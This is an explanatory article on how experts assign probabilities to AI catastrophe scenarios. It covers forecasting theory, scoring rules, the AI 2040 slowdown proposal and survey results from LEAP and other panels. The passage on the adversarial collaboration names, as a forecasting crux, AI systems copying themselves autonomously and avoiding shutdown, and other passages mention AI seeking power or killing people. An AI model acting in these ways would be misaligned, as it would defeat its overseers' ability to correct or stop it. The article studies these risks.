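# Expert Probabilities for AI Catastrophe Scenarios and the Low Odds Given to a Cooperative Slowdown

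## Scenario probabilities and how forecasts are judged

A scenario probability is a forecaster's estimate of how likely one possible course of future events is. In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence, people give probabilities for a race between developers, an international agreement to slow down, and outcomes as bad as human extinction. These probabilities are judgements, because the events have no close precedent and nobody can calculate the odds by counting past cases. The methods for stating and checking such judgements come largely from philosophy, statistics and weather forecasting.

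In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a long scenario in which the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes the best humans at everything while also being faster and cheaper. In the scenario it arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group's announcement calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction, though the group thinks it plausible enough to aim for. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise a long interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the authors give the plan or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance. They are therefore recommending an agreement that they don't expect to happen. Kokotajlo defends this position in Axios' *First look*, arguing that it is still good to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen. Whether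 that is reasonable depends on what a 10 percent chance of a treaty means.

### The probability of an event that happens once

The most familiar meaning of probability is frequency. If a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, the probability of heads is about one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains why this view has difficulty with single cases. A coin tossed only once has a heads frequency of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and elections and civil wars do not repeat. The mathematician Richard von Mises therefore held that "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to a single person. By the same standard, a 10 percent chance of a US–China agreement on AI would be meaningless.

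Looking at similar cases helps only partly, because someone has to choose which cases count as similar. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The encyclopedia's example is a man's chance of living to 80, which differs depending on whether he is grouped with males, non-smokers or male non-smokers. An AI agreement can likewise be grouped with arms control treaties, deals between Washington and Beijing, or attempts to restrain a profitable technology, and there is no reason to expect the same success rate in all three groups.

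Forecasters of AI scenarios therefore use probabilities to express degrees of belief. The traditional way to measure a degree of belief is with a bet. As Rabinowicz and Eriksson explain, a bet is fair for a person who would be as willing to sell it as to buy it, and the price divided by the prize is that person's degree of belief. For example, someone who considers 5 dollars a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the two governments sign has a degree of belief of 0.05 that they will, or odds of 19 to 1 against. The price makes sense even if the signing happens only once or never.

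Betting prices also show why degrees of belief should obey the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 percent to an agreed slowdown, 30 percent to a unilateral one, and 35 percent to a slowdown of either kind. An opponent pays her 35 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on any slowdown, then sells her separate dollar tickets on the two kinds for 10 and 30 cents. She pays 40 cents and receives 35. If either kind of slowdown happens, she collects a dollar on one ticket and owes a dollar on another, and if neither happens, no ticket pays, so she loses 5 cents in every case. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and it can't be made against a person whose probabilities follow the rules.

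Betting works poorly for catastrophes because the winner may be unable to use the payout. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* add that a bet cannot reveal a person's probability for an event that nobody could ever verify. A common solution is to ask only what price the person considers fair, with no money changing hands. Some people would accept any price within a range, such as 5 to 15 cents, and that range describes their opinion better than a single number. A published range can also reflect disagreement among several people who each gave one number.

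### Branches and conditional probability

A scenario splits at decision points into alternative courses, called branches. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo describes a flowchart from *AI 2040* that shows five policies an American president could choose around 2029. The president can race at full speed, slow down by a few months while keeping the lead over China, or slow down and also sabotage China's programme. The president can also make a deal with China for either a verified slowdown or a complete halt. Three branches are enough for most purposes. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

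```
Decision point
├── agreed slowdown        0.10
├── unilateral slowdown    0.30
└── race                   0.60
                           ────
                           1.00
```

The three probabilities must sum to 1 if the branches are exclusive (no two can both happen) and exhaustive (one of them must happen). A forecaster who becomes more hopeful about an agreement must therefore lower the probability of at least one other branch. Both conditions are hard to meet. Kokotajlo says that there are more options than his five. The United States could, for instance, hold back on its own and hope that China follows. A careful forecaster therefore adds a branch for everything else, or defines the branches so broadly that nothing falls outside them. Branches can also overlap. Kokotajlo now thinks that serious regulation at home would make a deal with China more likely, and a country that took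 this route would slow down unilaterally before it did so by agreement. The forecaster needs a rule, such as the policy in force on a certain date, to decide which branch has occurred.

Further questions arise inside each branch, and these call for conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. The definition is a ratio:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), where P(B) is greater than 0.

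For a fair die, the probability of a 1 given an odd number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Reversing the order changes the answer, since the probability of an odd number given a 1 is 1. In an AI forecasting example from Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo puts the chance of "total catastrophe" at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt the plan. Rodriguez and Cox give no numerical threshold for the phrase. The 15 percent is P(catastrophe | agreed slowdown). If the chance of an agreement is 10 percent, the invented figure from the tree, then the chance of an agreement followed by a catastrophe is 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, or 1.5 percent. Mistaking this joint probability for the risk given an agreement, or the reverse, would produce a tenfold error.

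### Calibration and the Brier score

Probabilities that obey all these rules can still be badly wrong, because the rules forbid only inconsistency. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a person may hold perfectly coherent opinions that anyone else would call crazy. Forecasts therefore also have to be checked against how often events actually happen.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10 percent chance, about one in ten of them happens. Researchers can test calibration by grouping a forecaster's past forecasts by stated probability and counting the outcomes in each group. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, did this with 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Rain fell 7 percent of the time when the forecast probability was below 20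 percent, but only half the time when it was 80 percent or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. The test needs many forecasts because a single forecast can't be well or badly calibrated on its own.

Calibration is also too easy to achieve. A forecaster who knows that it rains on three days in ten can say 30 percent every morning and be right on average without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, separate calibration from sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. They report the view that a good forecaster aims for as much sharpness as calibration allows. In a small sample, sharper forecasts can be better but less well calibrated. Suppose one of two possible events happens and the other doesn't. A forecaster who gave each a 50 percent chance is perfectly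 calibrated. Another, who gave 90 percent to the event that happened and 10 percent to the one that didn't, is slightly miscalibrated, even though both of her forecasts were much better.

The Brier score captures both qualities in one number. In its usual form it is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

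A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who gives an agreed slowdown a 5 percent chance scores (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 if no slowdown happens and (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 if one does.

| Stated probability | Score if it does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 20% | 0.0400 | 0.6400 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

If no agreement comes, a forecaster who said 5 percent will have a better Brier score than one who said 20 percent, but by less than 0.04, which is too little to tell skill from luck on one question. If an agreement does come, the forecaster who said 20 percent will do better by about 0.26. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and doubles the scores on yes-or-no questions. He illustrated it with forecasts for ten days, three of them rainy. The forecasts scored 0.19, whereas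 a constant forecast of 30 percent would have scored 0.42 because it doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

Brier had a practical worry. Under many of the grading schemes of his day a forecaster could improve his marks by announcing something other than what he believed. His own score closes off this possibility, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose someone believes that an event has probability q and reports p. She expects the penalty (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, which comes to

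q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what she reports, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. If she believes the probability is 5 percent, her expected penalty is 0.0475 if she reports 5 percent, 0.05 if she reports zero and 0.07 if she reports 20 percent. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when reporting her true belief is the only way for a forecaster to minimize her expected penalty. A penalty equal to the distance between p and y is not strictly proper. Under that rule, a forecaster who believed 5 percent would expect a penalty of 0.095 for reporting 5 percent and only 0.05 for reporting zero, so anyone minimizing the penalty would report every unlikely catastrophe as impossible.

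The Brier score is not the only proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses it, while another site, Metaculus, uses the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The choice of rule matters for rare events. If one forecaster gives an event a 5 percent chance, another gives it 1 percent, and it happens, their Brier scores are close, at 0.90 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are 3.0 and 4.6 (using natural logarithms). A forecaster who gave it zero would receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

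All of this assumes that someone will eventually score the forecast. Someone forecasting human extinction knows that nobody will be left to do so if it happens, and someone who publishes odds on a website may never be scored at all. These forecasters may have other motives, such as avoiding a low figure for an agreement because it might discourage the officials who would have to negotiate it, or avoiding a high one because it might look like salesmanship.

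### Whose numbers they are

Most people who hear a forecast cannot check it and just adopt it. If a weather forecaster gives rain a 10 percent chance, a listener who trusts her will also give it a 10 percent chance. Philosophers write this as P(A | the expert's probability for A is x) = x. For AI scenarios, it is difficult to decide who deserves that deference, and the candidates have rather different credentials.

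Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of AI or its risks, regardless of their forecasting record. They may understand how a training run could go wrong but have no particular skill at turning that understanding into a percentage. Superforecasters are generalists who may lack this expertise but have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments, usually on questions about politics or economics that resolve soon enough to score. Their record is evidence that they are well calibrated on questions of that kind, but it doesn't establish that they are well calibrated on a technology without precedent.

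Scenario authors have spent months or years working out one course of events in detail, and often they are also domain experts. Kokotajlo, for example, once worked at OpenAI. Some also have a forecasting record. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander credits Kokotajlo with eerie accuracy about AI between 2021 and 2025, and says the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, foresaw the rise of coding agents in early 2026. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. A larger reservation is that these successes concern what AI systems can do, and are weaker evidence that the same people can predict whether two rival governments will sign an agreement. Authors may also be advocates. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) notes that Thomas Larsen, who led the project, had earlier founded an AI safety advocacy organisation. These reservations don't make their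 odds wrong, and an advocate who gives his own proposal a low chance is at least not exaggerating its prospects to promote it.

### Forecast, story and recommendation

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* both move forward year by year in concrete detail, but they make different claims. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027* was a forecast, in which the authors wrote down at each point their best guess at what was most likely to happen next. The whole sequence was still unlikely to come true exactly as written, because a series of events cannot be more probable than its least probable event. Removing every surprise would not have made it more realistic, since, as Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a scenario without any unlikely events is even more unlikely.

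An author who presents a story as plausible claims only that each event in it could happen and that the links between them make sense, not that this course is more probable than the others. Readers easily mistake plausibility for probability because added detail makes a story more vivid, even though it can only lower the probability that all of it happens.

*AI 2040* assumes that the American government follows its recommendations and tries to predict what would happen next. Alexander says that in the scenario the United States makes only good choices by narrative fiat, while every other country behaves naturally and will thwart America when it has reason to. Hamamoto likewise reports that the authors recommend adopting the plan and predict the effects that would follow. In the notation above, the scenario describes what happens given B, the agreed slowdown, while the odds of 5 to 20 percent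 are for B itself.

A person can therefore recommend a cooperative slowdown while thinking it unlikely, because a recommendation depends on how the outcomes compare, not on which is most likely. Kokotajlo likens a 15 percent risk of catastrophe under his own plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but he still considers every alternative worse. Similarly, a doctor can advise a patient to stop smoking while expecting him to continue. The low odds do matter in deciding how much effort the plan deserves, since work on an agreement that never comes might have gone into a second-best policy with better prospects. But that decision depends on how much the effort would raise the chance of an agreement, which can't be determined from a forecast of 10 percent alone.

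## What surveys and expert panels say about AI catastrophe

The value of an agreed slowdown depends partly on how dangerous AI would be without one. Researchers have been asking AI scientists, superforecasters and members of the public about that danger for roughly a decade. The median probabilities they report for this century range from about 0.1 percent to 20 percent. Some of that range is real disagreement, and the rest arises because researchers asked about different events and dates and chose their respondents differently.

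### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). Panellists answer a new set of questions about once a month and explain their answers in writing. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's medians are therefore midpoints of widely spread forecasts. Most of the panellists' forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence.

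The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end. In the survey's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause such an event if AI progress up to 2030 were slow, and if it were rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

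In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists and other groups using scenarios with the same names but more concrete descriptions. In their slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In their rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and does years of research in months or days. They told respondents to consider what AI could do, whether or not anyone had adopted it.

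The median LEAP expert gave these probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. By 2030, the rapid-progress figure is more than twelve times the slow-progress one, although both are small. The bottom right figure, 10 percent by 2100, is the most likely to appear in a headline, but it applies only if AI progress is rapid. An overall forecast would also require the probability of each scenario. Criticism of the wording of an earlier LEAP question about those probabilities led the Institute to revise its report.

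In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one that large occurred. A low estimate based on this argument assumes that governments will act, so it is poor evidence that they can safely do nothing.

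The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put it at 15 percent by 2100. The Institute computed AI's share of this total for each respondent, and the median share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and 30 percent under slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a disaster without it, while those who gave it a small share considered the other dangers substantial.

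The probabilities are much higher for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters have a reputation for playing down AI risk, but their median was slightly higher, at 70 percent. The public's median was 35 percent. Respondents most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

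The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered the benefits of AI and had no catastrophe question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to reach 95 years if progress up to 2030 is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The panel therefore associates rapid progress with ten more years of life as well as five times the risk of catastrophe, and anyone who uses the risk forecast to argue for a slowdown also has to account for the life expectancy forecast.

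### The 2022 tournament

LEAP panellists answer a questionnaire, whereas in the Institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters argued with one another. The tournament brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the others experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. It ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT.

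The tournament had four stages, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the Institute. Over these stages, participants worked in teams to refine their individual forecasts and their reasons for them. Each team summarized its members' main arguments. The Institute offered prizes for good explanations because it wanted to know whether people with strong arguments could make others' forecasts more accurate.

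Rewarding accuracy was harder because a Brier score requires a known outcome, and some questions would not resolve until 2100. For questions that reached beyond 2030, the Institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters and score better the closer they come. The Institute hoped that people who are good at this are also good at judging the evidence. But the score depends on guesses about other people, so it doesn't directly reward participants for reporting their own probabilities honestly.

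Reciprocal scoring may also favour a close-knit group. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while both groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. High scorers in both groups tended to give lower risk estimates. That would be a reason to trust the lower figures if reciprocal scores predict long-range accuracy, but there is not enough evidence to know whether they do.

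The tournament used the same definition of catastrophe as LEAP and defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The medians were as follows.

| AI-caused event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
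| Extinction | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The domain experts, about 30 participants who specialised in AI, gave extinction by 2100 a probability about eight times as high as the superforecasters did.

Several teams doubted that an AI could kill everyone even if it tried. They argued that the logistics would be very difficult, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of reaching millions of people in remote places. Other forecasters replied that there are many possible methods, including engineered pathogens and attacks on supply chains, and that an AI might need to succeed only once. Team members also disagreed about regulation, which some expected to reduce the risk and others expected to fail.

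Differences over when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, while the domain experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent, still six times as high.

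Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument, despite incentives to share good arguments. They say this would be puzzling if participants were methodically updating on evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think, especially in forecasts about distant events, which will never embarrass them. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long range.

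The first of these observations also has a more innocent explanation, because someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s should give ordinary forecasts for the 2020s and extreme ones for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, so the short-range forecasts have not shown that either group is more reliable.

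### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive project, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent eight weeks working together to find out why. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were all domain experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because the Institute picked people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the two groups doesn't measure how far apart typical experts and superforecasters are.

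Participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Over the course of the study, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. That left a gap of almost 20 percentage points, and many participants did not attribute the change to the arguments.

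The disagreement seems unlikely to come from a lack of effort or understanding. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. The Institute also asked them to look for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Participants' own estimates implied that the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points.

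The rules of probability help to explain why it was so little. Let C be the catastrophe and E some piece of alarming evidence. The definition of conditional probability implies

P(C|E) ≤ P(C) / P(E).

A sceptic who puts the chance of the catastrophe at 0.12 percent and the chance of the evidence appearing at 10 percent (an invented figure) can't raise her estimate above 1.2 percent when the evidence appears. A single discovery could raise it to 20 percent only if she had given that discovery a chance of no more than 0.6 percent beforehand. She might still come to agree with the other side after many small steps or one very surprising event, but not after a single result that she thinks reasonably likely.

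The two groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. The concerned participants mostly chose questions about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Sceptics put more weight on the development of lethal technologies and on real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Evidence that settled one group's doubts would therefore often not change the other group's views.

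Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, with the sceptics giving a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that it would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would happen after that. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, to a broader set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years that included large falls in population and very low well-being, so much of their dispute about 2100 is about how soon such outcomes might occur.

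Participants also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The Institute found a more general difference in outlook behind these disagreements. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. This is the reference class problem again, and participants still disagreed about which comparison to use after eight weeks of discussion.

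The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the results suggested that this may come from the position the group was defending, since people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, while their opponents can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

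For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Learning from well-informed colleagues may be sensible, but it also means that similar estimates from eleven people are not independent evidence.

### The survey of AI authors

Both of these projects relied on at most a few dozen AI specialists. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They found about 20,000 email addresses, and 2,778 people, 15 percent of those contacted, responded in October 2023. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, they paid participants and said little about the subject in the invitation. They found no sign that non-response had distorted the results much.

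Only about one respondent in ten reported having thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. This eases concerns about bias, since activists evidently did not dominate the sample, but it also suggests that many answers were quick impressions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. Respondents to the larger survey who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. This may be because studying the subject makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to study it.

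Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in several ways. In one question, they asked all respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes. These ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent.

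Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint of the paper, presents the three together.

| Event in the question | Respondents | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 51% |
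| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

The medians were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the outcome can't be more probable through loss of control than through all causes combined. Yet slightly more people gave the loss-of-control version at least 10 percent. Different people answered the two questions, and a four-point gap between groups of this size could be chance. A gap in this direction would also be expected if naming a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

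All three questions cover more than extinction. If AI systems took permanent control but left everyone alive, that could count as severe disempowerment, but not as a catastrophe or an extinction under the tournament's definitions, which depend on deaths.

For the first wording, the median was 5 percent but the mean was 16.2 percent. A mean can be far above a median when a minority gives very high answers. For example, if five people answer 2, 3, 5, 20 and 50 percent, the median is 5 and the mean is 16. The median better describes a typical AI researcher. The mean is also a legitimate summary, but it depends much more on the most worried respondents.

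The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, despite the news about AI in between. From 2022 to 2023, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, yet the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent. Respondents may have used 5 percent as shorthand for "unlikely, but worth worrying about", and few may have worked out a number. Grace and colleagues see the effects of wording as a sign that the answers may not be accurate. They cite an experiment by the tournament's organisers in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, with much lower answers from those who had seen examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less easily swayed.

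### Why the figures differ

The same technology can look mildly risky or almost certain to cause a disaster, depending on the threshold for what counts as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see their peers' reasoning, and revise their answers over several rounds (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*). The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, assuming no new measures to reduce AI risk. That sounds far more alarming than the 1 percent by 2030 that LEAP's experts gave even under rapid progress.

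However, the definitions of catastrophe are very different. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* defines it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. LEAP's definition requires more than 800 million deaths. Ordinary crime could come close to the $100 billion threshold. LEAP's median expert expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

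Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament considered nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, at 4 percent against 2.13 percent. But they considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, at 0.38 percent against 0.074 percent.

Studies also cover different periods, and an annual risk can't be compared directly with a risk for a century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a virology test. If the risk stayed at 1.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in 25 years would be 1 − 0.985²⁵, or about 31 percent. At 0.3 percent a year, it would be about 7 percent.

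The table below lists some of the main results, along with details that people usually omit when they quote the numbers. All the probabilities are medians except those from the Delphi study.

| Study and respondents | Event | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2026, experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Slow / rapid progress up to 2030 | 2% / 10% |
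| Tournament, 2022, superforecasters / AI experts | AI reduces humanity to below 5,000 people | 2100 | None | 0.38% / 3% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023, sceptics / concerned | AI causes extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | None | 0.12% / 20% |
| Survey of AI authors, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | None | None | 5% |
| Delphi study, 2025, experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Five years | No new measures against AI risk | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |

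The choice of respondents can matter as much as the question. LEAP's experts gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress. The tournament's AI experts had given the same event 12 percent without assuming rapid progress, though that assumption should normally raise the figure. This is weak evidence that experts became less worried between 2022 and 2026, because the panels had different members and the tournament had only 30 AI experts. Small panels also produce imprecise medians. Grace and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.49 to 10 percent for the tournament experts' 3 percent chance of extinction, and of 0.10 to 0.75 percent for the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

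People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are more worried still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience gave a mean of 50.5 percent before the event began, while AI authors had given a mean of 16.2 percent on the question from which the audience's was adapted. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of asking for an exact number, but they also note that the audience was self-selected.

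None of the probabilities in the table is conditional on an agreed slowdown. The closest is LEAP's 2 percent under slow progress, but that figure doesn't estimate the risk that would remain after a US–China deal. Progress could be slow because the technology disappoints, in which case dangerous AI might be decades away whatever governments do. Under a deal, developers might already know how to build dangerous systems, and safety would depend on both countries complying. LEAP's slow scenario also describes AI only up to 2030, which leaves seventy years for progress to speed up again before the forecast period ends in 2100.

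## How the wording of a scenario question changes the answer

LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe whole worlds, which are harder to check than whether two governments have signed a treaty. Suppose that in 2030 AI outperforms every freelance programmer but household robots still struggle to wash dishes. Parts of both the rapid and slow scenarios would have come true, and no official statistic would settle which had happened. It is similarly hard to tell whether a "slowdown" has happened. Whoever writes the question has to decide what will count as an answer and which alternatives to list beside it, and those decisions affect the probabilities people give.

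### A future panel as the judge

In LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had respondents read all three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid) and predict what percentage of panellists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The Institute can score the predictions once the panel has voted. The average expert predicted that 23 percent would choose rapid and 28 percent slow, which leaves about half for moderate.

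Panellists choose the scenario that best matches each possible world, so even a world with almost no progress would count as slow. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that the slow scenario still misleadingly suggests a minimum level of progress. It includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, whereas forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Respondents who see such a world labelled "slow" may raise their expectations. One of the report's authors replied that panellists understand what "best matching" means, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already happened.

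People can disagree this much because each scenario combines software with robotics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by May 2026 METR had measured a model that could do software tasks of about three hours with 80 percent success. That result is evidence about the programming in the slow scenario, but it provides little evidence about robotics tasks such as the dishwasher one.

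Other LEAP questions allow for smaller effects from AI. One uses the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by their effect on society, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. In spring 2026 the average expert gave AI a 70 percent chance of reaching level 8 or higher by 2040, and so about a 30 percent chance of staying below level 8.

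### Why a predicted share is not a probability

Murphy and colleagues originally presented the 23 percent as the average expert's estimate of the chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Bouchard pointed out that the panellists had instead predicted a share of votes. A candidate who is forecast to get 55 percent of the vote might have a 70 or 90 percent chance of winning.

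The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguished three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it. The Institute asked the third question, but described it in a footnote as the second and reported the answers in the main text as if they answered the first.

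These questions have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. Let p be her probability of rapid progress, a the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and b the share who would choose it if progress were not. Then

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

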